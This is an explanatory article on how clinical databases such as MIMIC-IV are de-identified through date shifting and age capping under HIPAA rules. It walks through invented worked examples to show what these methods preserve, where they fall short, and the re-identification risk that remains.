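# Date shifting, age capping and re-identification risk in de-identified clinical databases

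## Clinical databases, identifying details and the rules for removing them

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file of what its staff measure, order, prescribe, write and bill for a patient. Hospitals create these records to run care and collect payment, and researchers reuse them to study disease and, increasingly, to train and test artificial intelligence systems. Before giving records to outsiders, a hospital normally de-identifies them by removing or altering details so that a record no longer readily identifies the patient. Two such alterations are date shifting, which moves all the dates in one patient's record by the same secret amount, and age capping, which replaces the exact ages of very old patients with one common value. Both leave most of the record unchanged because researchers need that information, so someone might still be able to work out whose record it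 is.

### The MIMIC databases

The best-known openly available de-identified clinical database is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. Its records come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepare them with the hospital and distribute them through PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data.

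The original MIMIC held bedside-monitor signals for just over 90 patients, with details that its makers had copied from paper charts (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). MIMIC-II followed in 2010. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so it overlaps with MIMIC-III by about five years, and some hospital stays appear in both.

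The current release of MIMIC-IV is version 3.1, from October 2024; PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) still used it in download instructions in November 2026. It covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Of these, 223,452 were hospitalised, 546,028 times in all, and 65,366 spent time in intensive care. The 141,175 who were never hospitalised were seen only in the emergency department.

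For each patient the database can hold laboratory results, bacterial cultures, prescriptions, the doses that nurses gave, billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, and transfers between wards. For intensive care it also holds the bedside chart, which includes vital signs, infusions and fluid output. In MIMIC-III the average admission had 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Companion databases hold discharge summaries, radiology reports, emergency department observations and chest X-rays. They all use the same patient numbers and date offsets as MIMIC-IV, so a researcher can place an X-ray on the correct day of a hospital stay.

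AI researchers came to depend on these data largely because few similar data are accessible. Hospital data are usually slow and expensive to obtain, whereas anyone who completes a training course and signs an agreement can apply for access to MIMIC. Teams that test their models on MIMIC can also compare results. Thomas Heldt of MIT told Merchant, in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, that people working on machine learning and AI for health now dominate PhysioNet's user community. More than 15,000 publications cited the repository in 2025.

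Literature reviews also show how widely researchers use MIMIC. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,307 clinical studies that used open intensive care databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III and 247 used deep learning. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (2025) found that 10 of 22 studies used MIMIC data. MIMIC's records come from one Boston hospital, so a weakness in how they are de-identified matters to a large share of medical AI.

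### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

Names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers are direct identifiers because any one of them can be traced to a person with little further work. A quasi-identifier, such as sex, birth date or admission date, does not identify a person by itself but can do so in combination with others. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, showed in 1997 that such combinations can identify people.

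The Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees released a file on about 135,000 employees and family members. It gave copies to researchers and sold one to industry because it believed the data were anonymous. The file contained no names, but it did contain each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code (the US postal code). Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars (*k-Anonymity*, 2002), and it gave the same details with each voter's name and address. Matching the two files on these details linked names to diagnoses. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge and was in the insurance file. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

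Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population was probably unique on five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. Philippe Golle later calculated the share to be about 63%. Either figure is high enough to rule out publishing those details together.

The voter list may not have identified Weld conclusively. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the list had 54,805 names for a city of roughly 99,000 people. It omitted about 35% of adults and all children. Sweeney would not have seen an unlisted man with the same birthday in the same ZIP code, and the insurance record could have been his. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that area. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)<sup>173</sup>, or about 62%.

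That figure somewhat understates the strength of Sweeney's identification, because the list had already ruled out the registered men. If men of 50 registered at the same rate as other adults in the city, only about 61 of the 173 were unlisted, and the chance that none of them had the same birthday rises to about 85%. The list alone could not have removed the remaining doubt.

Massachusetts Governor William Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony on May 18, 1996, and the press reported the hospital, the tests and his discharge the next day with influenza. Barth-Jones argues that anyone with those facts could confidently pick out his stay in the hospital data without a voter list. Few patients get such coverage, so the case is a poor guide to the average risk. But it shows how much an exact admission date helps identify a record once somebody outside the hospital knows it.

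### The two HIPAA routes

Sweeney's result influenced the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule has protected health data since 2003 and binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that process data for them. It no longer restricts the use of data once they count as de-identified. A data holder can meet that standard in either of two ways, set out in 45 CFR 164.514, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR).

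Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert must consider whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS, the US health department, sets no number for "very small" in its guidance because the same data can be riskier in one setting than in another. Some experts give their findings an expiry date, since new data sources and faster computers can change the risk. HHS also tells experts to reduce the risk that a recipient could combine a data set with earlier versions, which applies directly to a database with several overlapping releases.

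Safe Harbor replaces that judgment with a checklist. The holder must remove eighteen kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The identifiers include names, contact details, record and account numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique number, characteristic or code. They also include places smaller than a state, although the holder may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.

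The regulation requires removal of "all elements of dates (except year) for dates directly related to an individual", such as dates of birth, admission, discharge and death. A stay that began on January 1, 2009 may appear only as 2009. HHS applies the same limit to the dates of laboratory tests, so a researcher working from an unaltered Safe Harbor file cannot tell whether a blood test came before or after an operation in the same year.

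The data holder may keep ages up to 89 but must remove higher ages and any part of a date that would reveal them, even the year. The holder may group these patients into "a single category of age 90 or older". HHS gives the example of a patient born in 1910 whose record shows care in 2010. Together, the two years reveal an age of about 100, so the birth year has to become "on or before 1920".

Removing every identifier on the checklist is not enough if the holder has "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. Its examples include a record that gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, and a birth of unusually many babies that the press had covered. Having read studies about re-identification does not amount to actual knowledge.

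The checklist works well against an attack like Sweeney's. HHS cites estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. Those estimates cover only demographic details, and a hospital record has thousands of other values. HHS accepts that laboratory results can be highly distinguishing but rates them as low-risk because they vary from test to test and seldom appear next to a name outside healthcare. It also says that the remaining risk under either route "is not zero".

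MIMIC-IV removes the Safe Harbor identifiers, but it shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random offset instead of reducing them to the year. It also gives everyone over 89 the same age value.

### Unique, matched or named

Claims about privacy in de-identified clinical databases often mix findings that mean quite different things. The seven invented patients below, each with one stay at an invented hospital, help distinguish these findings.

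| Record | Sex | Age | Year admitted | Nights in hospital | First sodium result (mmol/L) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 34 | 2015 | 2 | 139 | Asthma |
| 2 | Female | 34 | 2015 | 5 | 141 | Appendicitis |
| 3 | Male | 58 | 2015 | 3 | 136 | Pneumonia |
| 4 | Male | 58 | 2015 | 3 | 128 | Heart failure |
| 5 | Male | 58 | 2016 | 9 | 140 | Hip fracture |
| 6 | Female | 71 | 2016 | 4 | 133 | Stroke |
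| 7 | Male | 90 or older | 2016 | 6 | 137 | Pneumonia |

Suppose an attacker knows a patient's sex, age and year of admission. The records that match these details are the candidate set. For a man of 58 admitted in 2015, these are records 3 and 4, and the attacker cannot tell which is his. Sweeney based a standard of protection on this idea. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it occurs at least k times, so every candidate set has at least k members.

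Uniqueness is the share of records that are alone in their candidate set. For an attacker who knows sex, age and year, it is three in seven in this table (records 5, 6 and 7). An attacker who also knows the number of nights can separate the two women of 34, which raises uniqueness to five in seven. Adding the sodium result raises it to seven in seven. All three figures come from the same table, so a uniqueness figure means little without a list of what the attacker is assumed to know. A study that assumes the attacker knows a sodium result is assuming access that few outsiders have.

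Record matching means finding that two records probably describe the same patient or stay. Suppose the hospital publishes a second release with new record numbers, and one entry is a 58-year-old man who stayed three nights in 2015 and had a first sodium result of 128. Only record 4 in the first release fits him. The match doesn't reveal who he is, but it can still harm him because it combines details from both releases, giving anyone who later tries to identify him more information to use.

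Re-identification means correctly linking a de-identified record to a named person. For example, a local paper reports that Ruth Odell, 71, was admitted to this hospital with a stroke in 2016, and only record 6 fits. If the table covers every patient the hospital admitted, record 6 is Odell's and a reader who makes the match has re-identified her. If it covers only a sample, the match may be wrong even though only one record fits, because Odell may not be in the table and record 6 may belong to another woman of 71 who had a stroke that year. Matches to the Cambridge voter list had the same problem, since some residents were not on it.

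According to HHS, an attacker who wants to link a record to a person needs distinguishing data in the record, a source that contains names, and a way to relate the record to that source.

### Two factors of risk

Even a record that an attacker could name stays anonymous if nobody tries. Ferreira, Harbron and colleagues (2023), in *Anonymising Clinical Data for Secondary Use*, write the risk as a product:

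P(re-identification) = P(attempt) × P(re-identification, given an attempt)

If there is a one in 100 chance that a recipient will try to re-identify a patient, and an attempt would succeed one time in 11, the overall risk is one in 1,100. Re-identification can also happen without a deliberate attempt. A researcher may recognise a relative's unusual series of operations by accident, or a leak may expose the data to people who never signed a data use agreement. Each route has its own probability of occurring and its own probability of then leading to re-identification. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that route, and the total risk is the sum across all routes.

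The second factor depends on the data and on what the attacker knows. An attacker who is certain that the patient is in the table, and who picks at random from the candidate set, has a chance of success of one divided by the size of the set. In the invented table, with sex, age and year known, this chance averages five in seven. This is well above the three in seven records that are unique, because a guess between two records is right half the time. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use a limit of 0.09 for documents open to the public, which Ferreira and colleagues translate into a minimum group size of eleven. Date shifting and age capping reduce this factor by making candidate sets larger.

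The first factor is harder to estimate, since it depends on who holds a copy and what they might gain or lose. Data platforms try to lower it with named accounts, tracking and signed agreements. Ferreira and colleagues argue that where such controls are adequate, basic removal or replacement of direct identifiers may be enough. This argument relies heavily on a probability that nobody can calculate from the records themselves. MIMIC addresses both factors by altering the records and giving them only to people who have signed an agreement not to try to identify anyone.

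## How dates are shifted

Much of the value of a hospital record comes from the timing of events. A researcher studying whether early antibiotics help against sepsis needs to know how many hours passed between the blood test and the first dose, but seldom needs the calendar date. Date shifting hides the real dates while preserving the time between events.

### The basic method

The data holder draws a separate random number of days, the offset, for each patient and adds it to every date in every table of that patient's record. The holder then destroys the offsets or keeps them secret.

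Because every date in a record moves by the same amount, N, the difference between any two dates a and b stays the same: (b + N) − (a + N) = b − a. The shift therefore preserves the order of events, the length of each stay and the gap between stays. It also preserves clock times if N is a whole number of days.

Date shifting removes the real calendar date, so researchers cannot compare when different patients were treated. PhysioNet says that users of MIMIC-II cannot find groups of patients who were in intensive care at the same time, or separate patients treated before a given date from those treated after it. Researchers also cannot study how patients queue for care on a busy day, an example from *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, because the shift moves that day's patients to different dates.

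Records must be matched before their dates are shifted if the matching depends on real dates. *Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures* reports that the team matched data from different hospital systems before shifting the timestamps, because some of the matching relied on exact times. When matching signals from bedside monitors, the MIMIC-II team could not rely on names and record numbers alone, because staff had typed them into the monitoring station by hand and sometimes made mistakes. The team also compared dates, heart rates and blood pressures before accepting a match, and it released the unmatched signals with a time of day but no date.

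A data holder that plans to add data later must keep each patient's offset or a way to regenerate it. Someone must have done so for MIMIC-IV, because its companion databases share its offsets. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes software that regenerates offsets from a secret key. For each patient, it runs HMAC, a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and converts the output into a shift of 3 to 180 days in either direction. The same patient always gets the same offset, so the hospital doesn't need to store a list. But someone who obtained the key and the patient identifiers could recompute every offset, so the key needs as much protection as a list would.

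### One patient, two offsets

Suppose a patient enters hospital on a Tuesday in March 2015 and returns on a Saturday the following January. The table shows both admissions under two possible offsets.

| | Real date | Shifted by 50,000 days | Shifted by 50,036 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First admission | Tuesday, March 10, 2015 | Monday, January 31, 2152 | Tuesday, March 7, 2152 |
| Second admission | Saturday, January 16, 2016 | Friday, December 8, 2152 | Saturday, January 13, 2153 |
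| Gap | 312 days | 312 days | 312 days |

Shifting dates forward by 50,000 days moves each weekday back by one, because 50,000 divided by seven leaves a remainder of six. The offset is also 39 days short of 137 years, so an admission in early spring appears in midwinter. An offset of 50,036 days preserves both weekday and season, because it is exactly 7,148 weeks and only three days short of 137 years.

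The 50,036-day offset is more useful for research because hospitals work differently at weekends and see different illnesses in winter. It also reveals more about the true dates. Suppose the hospital's database covers the ten years from 2011 to 2020, and a reader knows that every offset is the multiple of seven closest to a whole number of years. The reader then knows that the first admission fell on a Tuesday close to March 7. Only about ten of the decade's 3,653 days fit, one for each year. If the holder had drawn the offset from all whole numbers in a wide range, the shifted date alone would not rule out any of the 3,653 days.

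Neither offset hides the gap of 312 days. Someone who knows both real admission dates can look for that gap without knowing the offset.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which is about hiding personal details from AI chatbots, excludes offsets that are divisible by seven or close to a whole number of years. Clinics are busier on some weekdays than on others, so a weekly pattern that survives can expose the shift. An offset can preserve the weekday but not the season, or the reverse. For example, a shift of 3,500 days moves Thursday, July 30, 2026 to Thursday, February 28, 2036. The exclusion itself reveals a little about the real dates, because if no offset is a multiple of seven, a reader who sees a Monday knows that the real day was not a Monday.

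### The three MIMIC releases compared

MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III kept weekdays and approximate seasons. The documentation for MIMIC-IV makes no such commitment.

| | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted dates | Several centuries ahead | 2100–2200 | 2100–2200 |
| Weekday | Kept | Kept | Undocumented, apparently lost |
| Season | Roughly kept | Roughly kept | Undocumented |
| Real period of care | Considered on special request | Hidden | Three-year group |

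For MIMIC-II, PhysioNet describes the offset as a number of days that is a multiple of seven and "generally close to a multiple of 365.25". PhysioNet's FAQ instead describes it as a number of weeks close to a multiple of 52. Over long shifts, only the first rule keeps dates in the same season. Fifty-two weeks are 364 days, so a shift by an exact multiple of 52 weeks slips by about a day and a quarter each year, and a shift of 137 years would move a March date to September.

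An early user guide, PhysioNet's *De-identification of patients' data*, adds that the database's developers drew each patient's shift independently from a uniform distribution. But the shifts preserved the weekday and season, so the number of years was almost the only random part. The developers also warned in the 2011 edition that the shifted data could not support studies of how care changed over time.

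MIMIC-III's date shifting preserves the day of the week, according to the 2016 paper by Johnson and colleagues that introduced the database and MIMIC's current online guide. Researchers have nevertheless disagreed about this. Faust, Feldman and Chawla (2019) compared weekend and weekday admissions in *Examining the weekend effect across ICU performance metrics*. Wang and Wu, who cited the 2016 paper, objected in *Caution should be taken when using electronic health record database* that nobody can recognise a weekend from shifted dates. Faust and colleagues replied with a line from MIT's code repository: "Day of week is retained." AI researchers also use the preserved weekdays. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) tests how a model trained on patients admitted on weekdays performs on those admitted at weekends.

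For MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues describe only a random shift into the future, "using an offset measured in days". The corresponding page of MIMIC's online guide, *Patient identifiers*, repeats much of the MIMIC-III text, even a passage about birth dates, though MIMIC-IV's patient table has no birth date column. The page omits the list of what shifting preserves, which suggests that the makers did so on purpose.

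Published counts also suggest that the shifted dates in MIMIC-IV don't preserve the day of the week. If the offsets ignore the weekday, two in seven admissions (28.57%) should fall on a weekend. In *The weekend effect on 28-day mortality in septic patients*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 5,792 weekend admissions among 20,261 patients (28.59%), three more than expected. Emergencies might spread evenly over a real week, but hospitals schedule most planned operations for weekdays, and 252 of the 923 patients who had elective surgery (27%) still appeared as weekend admissions.

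In the MIMIC-III data that Faust and colleagues used, by contrast, 4,346 of 16,406 patients (26.5%) were admitted at a weekend. That is about 340 fewer than an even spread across the week would give, a gap far too large to put down to chance. The weekend share was 23% among the stroke patients in *The weekend effect for stroke patients admitted to intensive care*, which also used MIMIC-III.

Weekdays in MIMIC-IV are therefore very probably random. Qu and colleagues found no difference in deaths between weekend and weekday admissions, but they were comparing two random groups, so they would have found none whatever the true effect. The counts don't show whether date shifting preserves the season. Without documentation, a researcher has no good reason to treat a January date in MIMIC-IV as winter.

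MIMIC-IV removes any date of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge. If the last discharge falls on January 1, 2150 in shifted time, the latest date of death that can appear is January 1, 2151. A blank date of death therefore means that no death was recorded within that year, and the patient may have died since.

### Anchor years

Because medical practice changes over time, researchers often need to know roughly when a patient received care. MIMIC-IV provides this through two fields. The anchor year is one year on the patient's shifted calendar, and the anchor year group is the three-year band of real years it corresponds to. There are five bands, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022. A third field, the anchor age, gives the patient's age in the anchor year.

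Suppose the invented patient, shifted by 50,036 days, has an anchor year of 2152 and an anchor year group of 2014–2016. The March 2152 admission took place in 2014, 2015 or 2016. The second admission is in shifted year 2153, so its window is one year later, 2015–2017. MIMIC's documentation uses the same reasoning. In general, if the anchor year is *a*, the group starts in real year *g*, and another stay falls in shifted year *s*, that stay took place between *g* + (*s* − *a*) and *g* + 2 + (*s* − *a*). The window stays three years wide unless it runs past the years the database covers.

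Each patient has only one anchor year, which Johnson and colleagues say is meant to avoid releasing information by accident. A second anchor could narrow the range of possible real years. If a patient had stays in shifted years 2152 and 2153, and the database gave 2014–2016 for the earlier stay and 2017–2019 for the later one, a reader could work out that the stays were in 2016 and 2017, the only consecutive years that fit.

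The bands are approximate when the offset is not close to a whole number of years. With the 50,000-day offset, shifted year 2152 corresponds to the real dates February 8, 2015 to February 8, 2016. For another patient, a shifted year that began in February 2016 would end in February 2017, outside the 2014–2016 band. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) allows for this by reporting results by group instead of calendar year. To predict deaths in intensive care, the researchers trained an AI model on the three groups up to 2014–2016 and tested it on 6,142 stays from the 2017–2019 group and 4,753 from the 2020–2022 group.

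MIMIC's anchor year is a shifted year between 2100 and 2200, so sorting by it does not separate earlier patients from later ones. The field names are easy to misread, and *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes the anchor year as the real year of admission and uses it to put patients in chronological order. A change of column name may have added to the confusion, because anchor_year_group was called anchor_year before MIMIC version 0.2.

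### Shorter shifts, elapsed time and separate offsets

Many data holders move dates by much less than a century. In *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (2025), researchers preparing medical images moved each of 322 patients' dates back by a different offset, between 1 and 365 days, and left clock times unchanged. With an offset of 200 days, the invented patient's admission on March 10, 2015 would appear as August 22, 2014. A reader who knows the method can tell that the real date falls within the 365 days after the one shown.

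Shifting dates this way reveals about as much as the year alone, and it needs no anchor year, because researchers can still follow changes over several years. But the shifted dates look real, so a user may mistake them for true ones. Dates near the start or end of a database are a particular weak point, since a shift can push them outside the period the database covers.

*PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* describes longer shifts with a looser rule than MIMIC-II's. The offsets are 50 to 100 years and keep the time of day, the weekday and the three-month season. If an offset can move a date anywhere within its season, a shifted date on a Tuesday in March could stand for any of about 13 Tuesdays each spring, compared with about one under MIMIC-II's rule.

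Another method is to remove dates altogether and record only the time since admission. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) introduced the eICU database in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*. It covers more than 200,000 intensive care admissions from across the United States and records times in minutes since admission. If the invented patient arrived at 9:15 and had a blood test at 14:30, the test would appear at minute 315. *Critical Care Database Comprising Patients With Infection* describes the same approach using hours instead of minutes.

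Elapsed time hides the time of day and the weekday as well as the date, which limits what an AI model can use. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* adapted a warning system that normally includes the time of day and the weekday, but had to leave out both because it used eICU data. If each admission starts its own clock, the 312-day gap between the invented patient's stays is also lost, unless the holder records it separately.

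A holder can also hide the gap between two stays by giving each stay its own offset. If the first stay moves forward by 20 days and the second moves back by 45, the gap shrinks from 312 days to 247. Each stay keeps its length and internal order, but a study of readmissions within 30 days becomes unreliable, and two stays close together may end up in the wrong order. A separate offset for the birth date makes the patient's calculated age slightly wrong, which matters most for infants. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, based on 3,950,145 stays in Paris hospitals, compares such schemes by how much they protect patients and how much they distort research.

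### Dates inside clinical notes

Dates in a table are in known columns, but in a doctor's note, software has to find each expression, such as "3/10", "last Tuesday" or "since the spring", before it can change it. The program that cleaned MIMIC-II's notes found 96.7% of the identifiers in a test collection. A single missed date can reveal the offset for the whole record, because anyone who finds the real date of an operation in a note can subtract it from the shifted date in a table. MIMIC-II's dates were moved far into the future partly so that any real date left in the text would stand out.

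One solution is to shift the dates in notes by the patient's usual offset. The system in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) first extends partly detected dates to the full date, for example when it has detected a day and month but missed the year beside them. It then shifts exact dates by the patient's offset and treats vague ones as intervals. "March 2015" means March 1 to March 31, so under the 50,036-day offset it becomes February 27 to March 28, 2152, and the note would read "February/March 2152".

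Notes and tables must use the same offset for a researcher to place an event mentioned in a note on the timeline of the tables. In early versions of MIMIC-III they did not, according to the release notes in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016). Dates in the notes still had the MIMIC-II shift, with years between 2500 and 3500, while the tables used 2100 to 2200. Version 1.4 corrected this.

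MIMIC-IV takes a simpler approach. Johnson and colleagues explain that two programs search the text, and three underscores replace whatever either program flags as an identifier. This avoids conflicting offsets but loses the timing of events that appear only in the notes.

CHoRUS, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, combines data from 15 sites for machine learning and artificial intelligence (CHoRUS, 2024), but leaves the notes at the hospitals. Under its *Standard Operating Protocol for Freetext Data*, which is still marked as awaiting approval, each site extracts the diagnoses, procedures and medications mentioned in its notes and converts them to standard codes. The site then sends a table that lists each code with the number of the note it came from, whether the note denies the finding, and how certain the finding is.

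Suppose a note reads: "Pneumonia in May 2013 while staying with his daughter in Maine. No fever today." CHoRUS would receive a code for pneumonia and a code for fever marked as absent. The daughter, Maine and the wording of the date would stay at the hospital, so nobody would need to find and shift that date in the shared text. However, developers cannot train a language model on the doctor's own words. They also depend on how well each site extracts the terms, because the protocol lets sites choose their initial method.

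## How ages are capped and birth dates reconstructed

Date shifting alone does not hide a patient's age, because the gap between birth and admission stays the same. Researchers want to know patients' ages because age affects almost every medical outcome. But very few people live to 95 or 100, so an exact age can make one of them much easier to identify.

*Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data* (Moffatt and Leshin, 2024) states that, as a rule of thumb, the risk a detail adds is inversely proportional to the number of people who share it. The 1990 census counted 1.02 million people aged 90 or older in the United States, but only 358 of them lived in Alaska, and fewer still shared any single age above 90. Suppose a hospital in Alaska treats a 103-year-old woman whose birthday party was reported in the local paper. Her age, sex and state may be enough to single her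 out. An age cap groups her with everyone else aged 90 or older, as the Safe Harbor rule requires.

### Age caps in the three MIMIC releases

MIMIC-II included a shifted birth date for each patient. If a patient was over 89 at the first admission, the developers moved the birth date so that the patient appeared to be 200 on that day. The gaps between admissions stayed correct, so a patient who returned three years later would appear to be 203. PhysioNet warns in the early user guide that these patients are extreme outliers in the data.

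The developers removed anyone who turned 90 during an admission and said they might add these patients later. The guide gives no reason, but a record that showed an age of 89 on Monday and a capped age on Tuesday would reveal the patient's birthday. The guide also has no rule for patients who turned 90 between stays, such as someone who was 88 at one admission and 92 at the next.

Johnson and colleagues explained in 2016 that patients over 89 appear in MIMIC-III to be more than 300 years old. A patient admitted in the shifted year 2150 would have a birth date around 1850. The MIMIC tutorial calculates each patient's age at first admission and puts anyone over 100 into a group labelled ">89", though any cut-off between 89 and 300 would select the same patients.

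MIMIC-IV replaced the birth date with the three anchor fields. According to MIMIC's *patients table*, a page of the online guide, anyone over 89 in the anchor year has an anchor age of 91, "regardless of how old they actually were". No patient therefore has an anchor age of 90 or 92, and a patient who was 91 has the same anchor age as one who was 105. Unlike 200 or 300, 91 is a believable age, so a user who has not read the documentation could easily take it as exact. That mistake does less damage, though, because recording 91 instead of 95 barely changes an average.

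A data holder can avoid inventing ages by using an open-ended category. HCUP's *NRD Description of Data Elements*, which documents a US government hospital database, states that the nationwide databases in the same family have grouped ages over 89 as 90 or older since data year 2012.

### Working out a birth year

A user can estimate a MIMIC-IV patient's shifted birth year by subtracting the anchor age from the anchor year. In an example from MIMIC's documentation, a patient with an anchor year group of 2008–2010 was 60 in anchor year 2153, so the shifted birth year is 2153 − 60 = 2093.

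The real anchor year is 2008, 2009 or 2010, and subtracting the age of 60 gives a birth year of 1948, 1949 or 1950. But a person who is 60 in early 2008 and has a birthday later that year was born in 1947, so the real birth year lies between about 1947 and 1950. For the same reason, the shifted birth year could be 2092 instead of 2093, and an age calculated from it can be off by a year.

The table applies this method to four patients. The 60-year-old comes from MIMIC's documentation, the 50-year-old comes from the 2023 paper by Johnson and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

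| Anchor age | Anchor year | Anchor year group | Shifted birth year by subtraction | Real birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2153 | 2008–2010 | 2093 | About 1947–1950 |
| 50 | 2150 | 2011–2013 | 2100 | About 1960–1963 |
| 88 | 2150 | 2011–2013 | 2062 | About 1922–1925 |
| 91 (capped) | 2150 | 2011–2013 | 2059 | About 1923 or earlier |

For the capped patient, the subtraction gives a birth year that looks as valid as the others but means little. The record shows only that this person was at least 90 at some time between 2011 and 2013.

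### Patients who pass 89 after the anchor year

Suppose the invented patient with an anchor age of 88 returns to hospital four years later, in shifted year 2154. Subtracting the shifted birth year gives an age of 2154 − 2062 = 92. The cap does not hide this age because it applies to the patient's age in the anchor year, when the patient was under 90.

If the capped patient also returns in 2154, the same calculation gives 95, but the true age could be anything from 94 upwards. The database therefore hides the ages of patients who were already 90 or older in the anchor year, but not of those who turned 90 later.

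MIMIC's documentation describes the cap only for the anchor year and gives no rule for patients who pass 89 by a later admission. Such admissions can occur, since the documented example discusses stays one and two years after the anchor year. The database's makers may handle these patients in a way they have not described. If they do not, the database reveals some ages over 89 to within about a year, which the Safe Harbor age rule is meant to prevent.

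One remedy would be to set every patient's anchor year to the year of their last admission. Anyone 90 or older by then would have a capped age, which would also make their calculated ages at earlier admissions uncertain. A small gap would remain because MIMIC-IV includes deaths up to a year after discharge, so a patient could leave hospital at 89 and die at 90.

Separate data sets can expose an age in a similar way. Moffatt and Leshin give the example of a patient who is listed as 89 in a data set from five years ago and as 90 in a current one. If both use the same code for the patient, a reader can work out that the patient is really 94.

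### Birth dates in the OMOP and FHIR versions

Many researchers use MIMIC-IV converted to a standard format, such as the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) Common Data Model. This model arranges different hospitals' data in the same tables so that one analysis program can run on all of them.

The OMOP format requires a year of birth for every person. When a source lacks one, the convention of OHDSI (2024), the research network behind the format, is to take the year from the birth date, or to estimate it from an age group if there is no birth date. If neither is possible, the data holder should drop all of that person's data.

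In *MIMIC-IV demo data in the OMOP Common Data Model*, Kallfelz, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2021) converted the records of 100 patients. Their project description does not give a formula for the birth year. The anchor fields are the only information about age in MIMIC-IV's patient table, so a sound conversion has to subtract the anchor age from the anchor year. The example patient in the documentation, who is 60 in the anchor year 2153, would get a birth year of 2093.

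OHDSI's conversion of Premier, another hospital database that supplies ages without birth dates, is similar. It subtracts the patient's age from the year of the first admission and leaves the month and day of birth empty. Some Premier visits list an impossible age of 999. The conversion ignores these values and drops patients who have no other age. A check for impossible ages would not catch the 91 used in MIMIC-IV, because 91 is a plausible age.

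Shifted birth years also conflict with OMOP's quality checks. OHDSI's convention treats a birth year later than the current year as a known error, so 2093 fails. Kallfelz and colleagues report that most of the problems OHDSI's checking tools found in their conversion came from MIMIC's date shift.

The second format, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), is a standard for exchanging records between computer systems. In *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*, Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) converted the whole database, which then covered about 315,000 patients. MIMIC's example patient record in this format has a birth date of May 6, 2128.

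The birth date cannot be a real birthday shifted by the patient's offset, because Bennett and colleagues worked from the released tables, which contain no birthdays. The year presumably comes from the anchor fields, and the day and month from some other date in the record, such as an admission. The team used a FHIR server to check every record's structure and codes, but a made-up birthday in the right format passes that check.

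A program that reads the birth date field will calculate an age to the day, although the data support an age only to within about a year. FHIR also accepts a birth year alone, which would have avoided this false precision. In either format, a capped patient's birth year looks like any other, so identifying capped ages requires checking the anchor age.

### Moving the birth date

Another approach keeps very old patients at 89 by moving their birth dates forward every year. In the OHDSI forum thread *ETL Process for persons over age 89*, mnlubke asked how to store these patients' birth years, and another member described the method with an example. A patient born on April 22, 1920 has an offset of 229 days, so her shifted birth date is December 7, 1920. On December 7, 2010, when she would turn 90 in shifted time, the hospital changes her birth date to December 7, 1921, so she stays 89. A year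 later it changes the date to December 7, 1922, which again keeps her at 89.

This avoids impossible ages and needs no special code for the very old. But the record has only one birth date, so each change also alters the patient's age at every past event. By the end of 2015 her birth date would be December 7, 1926. An admission in June 2001, when she was 80, would then appear to have happened when she was 74. Anyone with a 2009 copy of the database could also find the unaltered shifted date and work out her true age.

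A person's recorded birth year can change in such data. OHDSI's rules for converting a set of US Medicaid claims delete any person whose recorded birth years differ by two or more years. The rules make an exception for people who would be at least 90 even if the latest of those years were correct, because the data supplier moves the birth year forward once a person reaches that age.

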